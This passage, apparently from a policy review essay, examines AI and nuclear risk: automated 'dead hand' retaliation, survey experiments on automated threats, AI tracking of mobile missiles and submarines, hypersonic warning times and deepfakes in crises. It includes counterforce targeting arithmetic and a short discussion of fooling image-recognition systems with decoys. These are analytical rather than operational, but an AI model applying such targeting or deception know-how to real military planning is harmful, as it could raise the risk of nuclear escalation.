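Finally, Singer argues that militaries do not want this kind of AI. They buy AI to save time, money and staff, or to do things they do badly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of which moved or hid. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are mainly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance, so AI is less useful for them.

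The strongest evidence for this last point comes from China. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published, none of which were for AI to make nuclear decisions. But a military would be unlikely to publish a request for a system to automate nuclear launch. The absence of such requests is therefore very weak evidence unless the collection includes other sensitive nuclear work, such as communications for the missile forces.

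The technical objections are convincing against full automation, in which a machine would have to judge whether a nuclear war was worth fighting. They are weaker against conditional delegation, since Perimeter, for example, needed no training data to detect an explosion and check whether anyone in command still responded.

The article is also inconsistent about time pressure. It says the pressures that lead militaries to adopt AI elsewhere, including the pressure to save time, are absent in nuclear warfare. Yet it later warns that hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around sensors, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Singer concludes that governments should limit these weapons. Others see the shorter deadline as a reason to automate the response.

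### Why a frightened government might give it up

Lowther and McGiffin are among the few who openly recommend automation. They write that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. A president might not have time to understand the warning, choose a response and get the order out.

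Lowther and McGiffin consider three other solutions. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station fast missiles near its rivals, in the hope that shared fear would lead them to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see drawbacks in all three and offer AI as a fourth option, though they say they mainly want the United States to do something about the shrinking time it has to respond to an attack.

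Their 2024 article describes the fourth option in more detail. After the election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack faster than today's systems do and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

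Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has already decided. But when an attack doesn't match any plan exactly, the software has to judge which one is "closest". Suppose the president has planned for a strike by hundreds of missiles on American silos and for a single missile fired at a base overseas. The sensors then show twelve missiles heading towards a naval base in Hawaii. The software, not the president, would choose which plan fits, and this choice could determine whether thousands or millions of people die.

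As a safeguard, several different algorithms would have to agree before a component passed on its assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of three algorithms detects 95% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm in only one in a million harmless cases, but they will all detect a real attack only 86% of the time. In the other 14%, a person has to decide with even less time left. The errors are unlikely to be independent if the algorithms use data from the same satellites.

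A more basic problem with the argument is that a missile arriving in six minutes could kill the president but would not destroy submarines hidden at sea. The urgent question is therefore who can order a launch afterwards, and a successor or a commander could do that. In a reply titled *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien wrote that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

Other states may be less sure that their weapons would survive an attack, so Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects them to take more risks with AI. A government that could lose its whole arsenal by missing the start of an attack has more reason to accept false alarms in return for speed than one that could still retaliate later. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack, while American officials worried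 more about a false alarm.

The Soviet Union also fits this claim. From the late 1970s, its leaders increasingly feared an American first strike, and the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to warn them when they would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched the leaders' fears, so the program's output made the leaders more afraid. But Horowitz and colleagues already knew this history when they made their argument, so it isn't an independent test. A better test would be whether states with small or vulnerable arsenals automate more than the United States does, but secrecy makes that hard to find out.

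If Horowitz is right, the danger could fall in some countries as their arsenals grow. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, which might make its leaders less tempted by automation. The build-up could also frighten China's rivals. Lowther and McGiffin cite it as a reason for an American dead hand, although the United States has one of the world's most secure nuclear forces. The appeal of automation seems to depend on how secure people feel, and analysts in the same country can disagree about that.

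The type of regime may matter too. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control of them. Austin Long, in the essay for the Federation of American Scientists, raises a similar concern about regimes where the leader has no trusted successor. Such a leader may not want to give a general the authority to launch, because a general, unlike a machine, could use it to take power.

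This is probably the best answer to Singer. Leaders do guard their power, but Singer's argument is mainly about leaders who are alive and able to decide. A dictator can keep complete control while alive and still want a system that will retaliate after his death. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion among analysts, draws a similar distinction between countries. According to its summary, the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does.

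### Would a machine make a threat more believable?

Perimeter was designed for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more that a government could use automation to win a crisis it had started. A nuclear-armed state may assume that a threat against it is a bluff, because carrying out the threat would probably mean destruction for both sides.

The strategist Thomas Schelling described how a country can use a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. In his example, two mountain climbers are tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in for fear of a slip. Strategists also compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In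 theory, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up the choice in the same way, because the computer will carry out the threat even if doing so is suicidal.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

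In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the ordinary one.

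| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

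In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the ordinary one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported military action. Among the MPs surveyed, a nine-point difference is only about ten people.

Making the threat explicit mattered more to MPs than automating it. The earlier version of the study includes a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after this warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat and 39.1% after an automated one.

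The public's answers contain a puzzle. Let *q* be the chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line, and *a* the chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons by mistake if NATO does not. The nuclear risk that NATO avoids by backing down is

R = q − a

In the first experiment, automation raised people's estimates of both *q* and *a* by about the same amount, so R hardly changed. The automated threat still made people more willing to back down, which it should not have done if they had considered only these risks. They may have assumed that Russia would turn the system off after the crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

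The experiments suggest that an automated threat may have some extra effect, at least on people who believe the system is on. In a real crisis, a government would find it hard to prove that it was. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that automation is software, so a government might give up its ability to back down without being able to show anyone that it had. A government might also get much of the benefit without building a system, by persuading foreign intelligence agencies that it had one, since participants were reacting to a report about a machine. The study is therefore better evidence of an incentive to announce an automated system than of an incentive to build it.

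### What governments have promised

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers presents the two as prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but calling for a human in the loop is weaker than prohibiting autonomous decisions. Singer accepts that governments could also change or ignore their laws. He thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide, in which case the agreement did little to change what they would have done.

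Both texts clearly rule out full automation, but may not rule out the other arrangements. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that their system keeps a human in control because a president chooses the responses and turns on automatic mode. Perimeter, as Horowitz and colleagues describe it, would probably comply because an officer makes the final decision. Poseidon would probably comply too if a person ordered the launch. A useful agreement would have to state when the human must act and whether a choice made months before an attack is enough.

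The agreement between Biden and Xi also covers only two countries. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no public commitment comparable to those of the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France. But Jensen and colleagues count Russia among the states that have promised human control. This disagreement probably comes from different standards for what counts as a promise.

Little has followed from the understanding with Xi, though a speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as the participants knew, President Trump had not rescinded it. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear attack, but says diplomacy and legislation are failing to keep up with the technology.

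## Finding and destroying hidden nuclear forces

Even if a government keeps AI out of its own nuclear command, an opponent could use AI to find its hidden missile launchers and submarines and destroy them before they fire. These weapons are safe only because nobody knows where they are. An attack that left the victim nothing to retaliate with would be what strategists call a "splendid first strike". Several recent studies put such a strike at least decades away, which would make it a distant risk, but governments may react to the possibility long before then.

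Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath camouflage nets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has no such trucks because the public would not have tolerated nuclear weapons on ordinary roads. The United States relies more on submarines, which carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons. Missile silos are not hidden, but AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one.

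### From a sensor reading to a strike

Winter-Levy considers tracking missile trucks a natural job for AI. Satellites, drones and radio intercepts may all pick up traces of a truck leaving its base, but the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can examine, and software can go through it much faster. Developers also have pictures to train the software on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

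The software then has to distinguish the truck from a decoy or a timber lorry. Using several kinds of sensor works better than using one, because a dummy that looks right in a photograph may give off the wrong heat.

Keeping track of the truck is harder than finding it once. If it drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after the last sighting, it could be anywhere in a circle with the area

A = π(vt)²

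A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after a ten-minute gap in satellite coverage. After thirty minutes the area is nine times as large, about 1,260 square kilometres. It is smaller if the launcher has to stay on roads. According to a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, analysts have played down coverage gaps of tens of minutes, which would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen.

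Mobile launchers can also move while the attacking missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model with a ten-minute missile flight, in which even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is at the moment of firing needs three 475-kiloton warheads to cover it, or five of 100 kilotons. Covering 100 launchers would take 300 to 500 warheads. AI can shrink the area the attacker has to search, but better image recognition does not shorten the missile's flight.

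In the same model, one or two nuclear cruise missiles are enough if fired from nearby, and even conventional weapons might be enough if launched from a few minutes' flight away. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) also warns that sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons together could threaten mobile nuclear forces without anyone using a nuclear weapon first. Geist and Lohn consider this conventional threat especially destabilising because a leader could threaten a conventional attack much more believably than a nuclear one. However, the attacker would have to move its forces close to the launchers, and the other side would probably notice.

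Submarines are a different problem because seawater blocks nearly all radar. Navies mostly listen for them, but a modern missile submarine is very quiet compared with shipping and other ocean noise. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that looks for faint wakes on the surface. Uncrewed vehicles could then follow the contact. Each stage can fail because the sound may come from something else, the vehicle may run out of power, or the submarine may escape. Missing a submarine is also worse than missing a truck because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

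The attacker would have to do all this for every truck and submarine at about the same time, and hit the silos and air bases too. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets.

### What a 95% success rate leaves behind

If an attacker has the same probability *p* of finding each of *n* targets, and each success or failure is independent of the others, then

P(finds all) = pⁿ

and on average n(1 − p) targets escape. As an illustration, take ten targets. With a 90% chance of locating each one, the attacker finds all ten only about 35% of the time. With 99%, it finds them all about 90% of the time.

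Larger forces are much harder to eliminate. If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none survive is only 0.6%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

But the failures might not be independent. A new kind of decoy could fool the same software everywhere, or cloud could cover a whole region. In the extreme case, the attack has a 95% chance of working against every launcher and a 5% chance of working against none.

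| Outcome for 100 launchers | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that survive | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none survive | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that all survive | Practically zero | 5% |

Shared failures leave the average unchanged, but they make a perfect strike far more likely and also create a real chance of facing the entire arsenal in reply. The attacker could not easily find out whether its failures would be shared, because a test against ordinary trucks would not reveal a trick that the defender was saving for a war.

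Specialists also disagree about whether five surviving launchers would be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy describes two schools. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They think AI that falls well short of enabling a splendid first strike could still matter a great deal. The two schools could therefore accept the same estimate of AI's performance and still disagree about the danger.

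Missile defence deepens this disagreement because a system that would fail against hundreds of missiles might stop the handful that survive a first strike. AI could help it distinguish warheads from decoys, but the country under attack can build decoys more cheaply than the attacker can build interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

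### The dispute at RAND's workshops

At RAND's San Francisco workshop in 2017, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. These networks train one neural network to make increasingly realistic fakes by testing them against another that tries to spot them. The second group thought that almost any learning system can be fooled, and that states would exploit this to hide their launchers.

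The second group had some striking evidence. Researchers had already made an AI misclassify images by making changes too small for people to see, and they did not need access to the AI to do it. A missile crew has a harder job because it cannot edit the pixels in an American satellite image. It has to alter the truck or its surroundings instead. The disguise also has to work against heat, radar and radio sensors, and the crew may never learn whether it did.

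But the crew does not have to fool the AI every time, because the attacker may have failed if deception saves even a few launchers out of 100. So the nuclear specialists could be right that AI would find most of the launchers, and the second group could also be right that no attacker could count on finding them all.

At the third workshop, officials and policy specialists suggested attacking the sensors and communications links instead of the AI. This avoids the technical argument, but a government that suddenly lost its satellites might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, expects states to reserve anti-satellite weapons for a crisis or war because using them would be so provocative.

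Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND paper, has since put more emphasis on deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", helping armed forces hide more than it helps them see.

### Acting on a fear

The Alarmists at RAND's workshops thought that fear of a tracking system could be dangerous even if the system did not work. Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that already works, because a government that thinks it may soon lose its missiles can still fire them. A system with no hope of working would not cause that fear.

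A government that fears AI could help an enemy find and destroy its hidden nuclear forces could build more warheads, put more of them on trucks and move the trucks faster. It could also tell crews to use their radios less and let them launch without waiting for orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) warn in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, republished from *Foreign Affairs*, that such precautions make escalation and accidental launches more likely. They worry particularly about India and Pakistan, which have less money for managing nuclear weapons and less experience doing so.

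Russia's behaviour gives the Alarmists' argument some support. Russian military writers have argued for years about how vulnerable their forces are to the United States. At the start of this century, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later developed the Sarmat, a new large silo-based missile with several warheads. Geist and Lohn think Russia changed course because it feared its mobile missiles were becoming vulnerable. The Sarmat's silo would be unlikely to survive a surprise attack without added protection, which Russia hoped to provide with a defensive system called Mozyr. Geist and Lohn think the missile also commits Russia to something close to launching under attack.

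It is much harder to show that AI caused it. Geist and Lohn also mention Russian fears of American missile defences, and a large missile with many warheads is a natural response to those defences. The same fears could also explain Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo.

China's navy admits in internal documents that its crewed submarines are already highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance, according to *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission (Horowitz 2026). This is unusually direct evidence of fear, but of existing surveillance, not future AI. China is also expanding its arsenal, perhaps because it worries about a disarming strike, but it could equally want status or an advantage in a crisis over Taiwan. Geist and Lohn write that Russia and China both "appear to believe" the United States wants to use AI against their nuclear forces, but give much more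 detail about Russia.

Russia and China have reasons for suspicion. In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the rule-based AI of the time against Soviet mobile missiles. Its software would have turned reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for crewed B-2 bombers. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to train AI to outperform people at tracking tasks at sea. In FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken concluded that the search for mobile missiles was extending to nuclear weapons and giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces.

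Russia and China probably fear for their hidden weapons, and the fear seems to have affected what Russia builds. How much AI adds to this fear is unknown. Better evidence of its effect would be a change aimed specifically at AI, such as camouflage designed to defeat image recognition, or new orders to launcher crews after an American AI project became public.

### Submarines and launchers in the debate of 2025 and 2026

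Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They accept that AI will make trucks and submarines easier to find, but argue that an attacker needs near certainty, so the defender only has to create doubt. Many ways to do this are cheap. A country can hang nets over its roads, build dummy launchers or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, all without AI as good as the attacker's.

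In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Tom Stefanick (2025) makes the most detailed case that submarines will remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. Better algorithms cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas, because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to detect that they occasionally collide underwater.

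Stefanick's second argument is that geography should let new sensors and underwater drones help the defender first. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay in "bastions", areas near home where aircraft, mines and other submarines can protect them. Sensors and drones are much easier to install and maintain there than off a distant enemy's coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt in these waters, with about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

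Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. The paper finds that only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improves detection, and that the gain is gradual. It considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Climate change may also help submarines hide, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that the range of acoustic detection is shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

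In an earlier Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues were more pessimistic, warning that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden may become "insuperable". They looked ahead to the 2050s and considered broad areas of science instead of particular devices, which probably explains much of the difference from Sanchez. Their approach allows for sensors that nobody has invented yet, which a study of known technologies can miss, but it cannot show that such sensors will ever exist.

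China is trying to build something like a transparent ocean in the waters near its coast. Horowitz describes a planned network of seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI layer called the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine their data. The project is still at the research and prototype stage, and Horowitz thinks full transparency is unlikely because underwater communication is difficult. But even partial success could threaten American attack submarines in a narrow area such as the Taiwan Strait. It would threaten American missile submarines much less, because they do not need to go there.

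Govind Pimpale, by contrast, argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could speed up research so much that one country could design and deploy new detectors, more precise missiles and better missile defences on a large scale. Stefanick's and Sanchez's objections mainly concern what better algorithms and foreseeable sensors can do, and apply less to a country that could suddenly afford vastly more sensors. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, but expect testing, military bureaucracy and the fear of being wrong to slow even a country with a large lead in AI.

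Both sides can find support in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Moscow was also slow to respond. A defender can therefore fall behind for years. But Winter-Levy says that even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy every Soviet weapon at once.

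The outcome may depend on whether one country's detection improves faster than its rivals can adapt. If the improvement requires millions of underwater sensors or a huge missile-defence system, rivals will see the construction and have time to respond. If it comes from better software running on data the United States already collects, they may see nothing. They would then have to guess whether their missiles were still hidden, possibly during a crisis.

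## Risks from AI used outside nuclear command

AI could also help cause a nuclear war even if it is never used in nuclear command or to find hidden missiles. It could speed up a conventional war beyond what leaders can follow, produce a forged video that reaches a president, or help hackers break into a warning network. Peter W. Singer thinks no government will let a machine make the launch decision, and he finds risks like these more realistic. In AI Frontiers, he argues that AI could already be making war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

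Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, are less worried. They examined six ways AI might contribute to future wars of every kind, so the last column of the table below adds how each might involve nuclear weapons.

| Path | How AI could contribute to war | Possible nuclear connection |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state with a new military or economic advantage sees a chance to attack | The advantage might include finding a rival's nuclear forces |
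| Preventive war | A state attacks before a rival can gain such an advantage | The rival may already have nuclear weapons |
| Cheaper aggression | Lower human and material costs make war more tempting | A cheap conventional war could escalate |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders deflect anger about economic and social turmoil by attacking abroad | The leader or the victim may have nuclear weapons |
| Accidental actions | AI takes military action that nobody intended | It might hit a radar or base that nuclear forces use |
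| Distorted decisions | AI gives leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | The advice may concern a nuclear crisis |

The four researchers conclude that these paths are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight add some protection. This contradicts Singer less than it seems to, because the conclusion is only about how wars start. A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI and then turn nuclear because AI made it faster or more confusing. The conclusion also relies partly on nuclear deterrence, so it would be weaker if AI damaged deterrence.

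### Does a manoeuvring missile leave single-digit minutes?

The AI Frontiers article claims that hypersonic weapons cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. This applies mainly to *boost-glide* weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27. A rocket lifts a glider above the atmosphere and releases it. The glider drops back into the thin upper air and coasts towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound, turning on the way.

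A single-digit figure does exist. The American Foreign Policy Council (2019) quotes a RAND calculation for missiles with a range of 3,000 km. A radar on the ground would detect an ordinary ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact, but a glider only about six minutes before. The reason is the curvature of the Earth. Radar can see an object at height *h* from a distance of roughly

d ≈ √(2Rh)

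where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. A warhead 1,000 km up comes into view from about 3,600 km away, and a glider 40 km up from only about 700 km.

However, this comparison starts from 12 minutes instead of 15 to 30, and it leaves out satellites. Since the 1970s, the United States and Russia have had infrared warning satellites that detect a rocket's bright exhaust at launch. A long-range glider needs the same kind of large rocket as an intercontinental ballistic missile.

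Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated such a flight using data from an experimental American glider. The glider begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, when it has covered 3,100 km and is moving at 6.1 km/s. If its target is 8,100 km from the launch site, the remaining 5,000 km would take almost 14 minutes even at that speed, for a total of nearly 24 minutes. Air resistance slows the glider all the way, and a ballistic missile on a low path (a "depressed trajectory") would arrive sooner. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to reduce response times meaningfully.

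The article's claim that warning time drops from 15–30 minutes to single digits seems to mix satellite warning of a long-range ballistic missile with radar warning of a medium-range glider. Single-digit warning is still possible for a country that has no warning satellites and may have to rely on radar, or when a missile of any type is fired from close by. But ballistic missiles could already leave this little time because they can also fly low, as Queen's University's *Canada's Hyper-fixation on Hypersonic Technology* (2026) points out.

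Officials have been less confident about the satellites. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, writes that defence officials consider current satellites insufficient to detect and track hypersonic weapons. One former Pentagon research chief said hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites normally track. Tracy and Wright accept that a glider is dimmer than a rocket, but calculate that older American satellites could still see a glider for about the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones for nearly all of it. Once the newer satellites lost sight of it, the glider could veer at most about 200 km to the side. Some of this dispute may be about what the satellites are for, since shooting a glider down requires much more precise tracking than knowing that one is coming. The satellites meant to improve tracking are late and over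 budget, according to GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026).

Gliders probably reduce what a president knows about an attack more than they reduce the time to respond. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a glider's target is harder to predict than a ballistic missile's. A president might have 20 minutes but spend most of them not knowing whether the glider was heading for the capital, a missile field or a naval base. A glider could also come from an unexpected direction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, China has reportedly tested one on a rocket that first enters orbit, which might let it approach over the South Pole and avoid American warning systems.

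Very little of this is due to AI. Singer writes that gliders use AI-enabled control and navigation to adjust their course, and better software might help them avoid defences. But their flight time depends on gravity, lift and drag. A glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km, whatever its software. The United States was also already pursuing these weapons in the early 2000s. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, blame the time pressure largely on some states' reliance on vulnerable silo-based missiles and launch on warning.

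Singer treats short warning as an immediate risk because these weapons exist. Tracy and Wright conclude that they mostly don't perform as advertised. Tracy's later work on the war in Ukraine, discussed in the Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), also suggests this. Patriot defences intercepted Russia's Kinzhal and Tsirkon missiles, and the alarm over another new missile, the Oreshnik, soon faded. But those were regional strikes, so they provide little evidence about intercontinental warning times.

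On the other side, two former heads of the US Air Force and Army write in a foreword for the Atlantic Council that the hundreds of hypersonic weapons fielded by American adversaries are a "paradigm shift". They are mainly concerned about attacks on American forces and allies abroad, where missile flights are shorter. RAND's *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* warns that the spread of these missiles beyond the United States, Russia and China could lead other powers to keep their strategic forces on a hair trigger. That risk is more distant because the missiles have to spread first.

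The calculations don't help if leaders believe the shorter figure. Lowther and McGiffin based their case for an American "dead hand" on shrinking warning times, so an exaggerated estimate could still push a government towards a dangerous policy.

### What AI did in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). In the first four weeks they hit more than 10,000, or about one every four minutes. AI tools combined intelligence and helped rank the targets and put together the strikes. Iran used AI too, for instance to track tankers and American helicopters. Its crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find them, a cycle that one military analysis called a "90-second war".

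Singer writes that nobody has connected AI's role in the war to fears about AI and nuclear weapons. The chatbot-assisted report that almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship is at least a partial exception, since it could have caused a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. Otherwise Singer seems to be right, but the war was an easy test because Iran had no nuclear weapons. American planners did not have to worry that a strike on a radar or missile base would look like the start of an attack on a nuclear arsenal.

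In a war with China or Russia, targeting mistakes would carry a nuclear risk. Trinkunas and Lin point out that many satellites, communications networks and missile launchers serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker may destroy a radar to protect its aircraft, and the other side may conclude that the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear strike. Faster targeting gives both sides less time to notice such a mistake. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in every thousand targets is part of the enemy's nuclear warning system and nobody on the attacking side realises it. At 50 targets a day, the attacker would hit such a target about every three weeks. At the rate of the Iran war, it would hit one about every three days, and might hit a second before diplomats had explained the first.

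In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, compares future combat to stock trading, where computers act in milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes" before people could step in. In a "flash war," each side's machines would react to the other's faster than commanders could follow. The comparison leaves out that an exchange can halt trading and sometimes cancel bad trades, whereas nobody can undo an air strike.

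A flash war still requires both sides to let machines respond without human approval. As far as anyone has reported, people approved the American strikes in Iran. If a risk counts as immediate once someone has fielded the technology, fast AI-assisted targeting is an immediate risk, but a flash war is more distant. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that most writing on military AI focuses on flash wars and arms races and pays less attention to how AI could help a state bargain. A government that understood its rival better might find a limited option it would otherwise have missed. That seems plausible in a slow crisis, but it would help little if events moved faster than the government could read the reports.

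### Forged evidence in a crisis

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In another fake in 2023, Vladimir Putin appeared to declare a full mobilisation. Neither seems to have fooled a government. Singer says that AI-generated fakes have since misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

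Such a mistake can happen without AI. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to a fake news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, writing that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false and the matter ended there, but this happened during a calm week. AI makes forgeries easier to make and more convincing, and someone could release hundreds of them during a border clash between India and Pakistan, when officials have less time to check.

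Johnson (2023) argues in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that AI-powered fakes and cyber operations amplified the nuclear threats in the Ukraine war. Two of the examples support this poorly because they are claims that governments made themselves, without needing AI. Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material, and Zelensky alleged that Russia had planted explosives at a nuclear power plant.

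A fake video is more likely to do harm by changing how leaders interpret a warning from another source. It seems unlikely to start a nuclear war alone, because it does not make missiles appear on a radar screen. In the earlier example of a warning system with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, an alarm had about a 1% chance of being real when the prior chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000. If a forged recording of enemy generals convinced a president that the prior chance was 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would seem about 50% likely to be real, even though the forger had not tampered with the warning system.

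The same fakes can make people doubt real evidence. A leader who has been fooled once may dismiss a genuine video of the enemy's president offering a ceasefire. Direct lines between leaders would help with both problems if each side could be sure who was speaking.

Armed forces are also preparing to deceive each other's software. Singer describes Chinese war games on how to "break intelligence", in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other perceives. This is closer than a viral video to what the Subversionists at RAND's workshops had in mind, and it could be more dangerous because false data would reach leaders through channels they trust. Leaders have fallen for public forgeries before, so the risk from those is immediate by most tests, but nobody has documented a case in which an AI forgery changed the alert level of nuclear forces.

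### Hackers and nuclear networks

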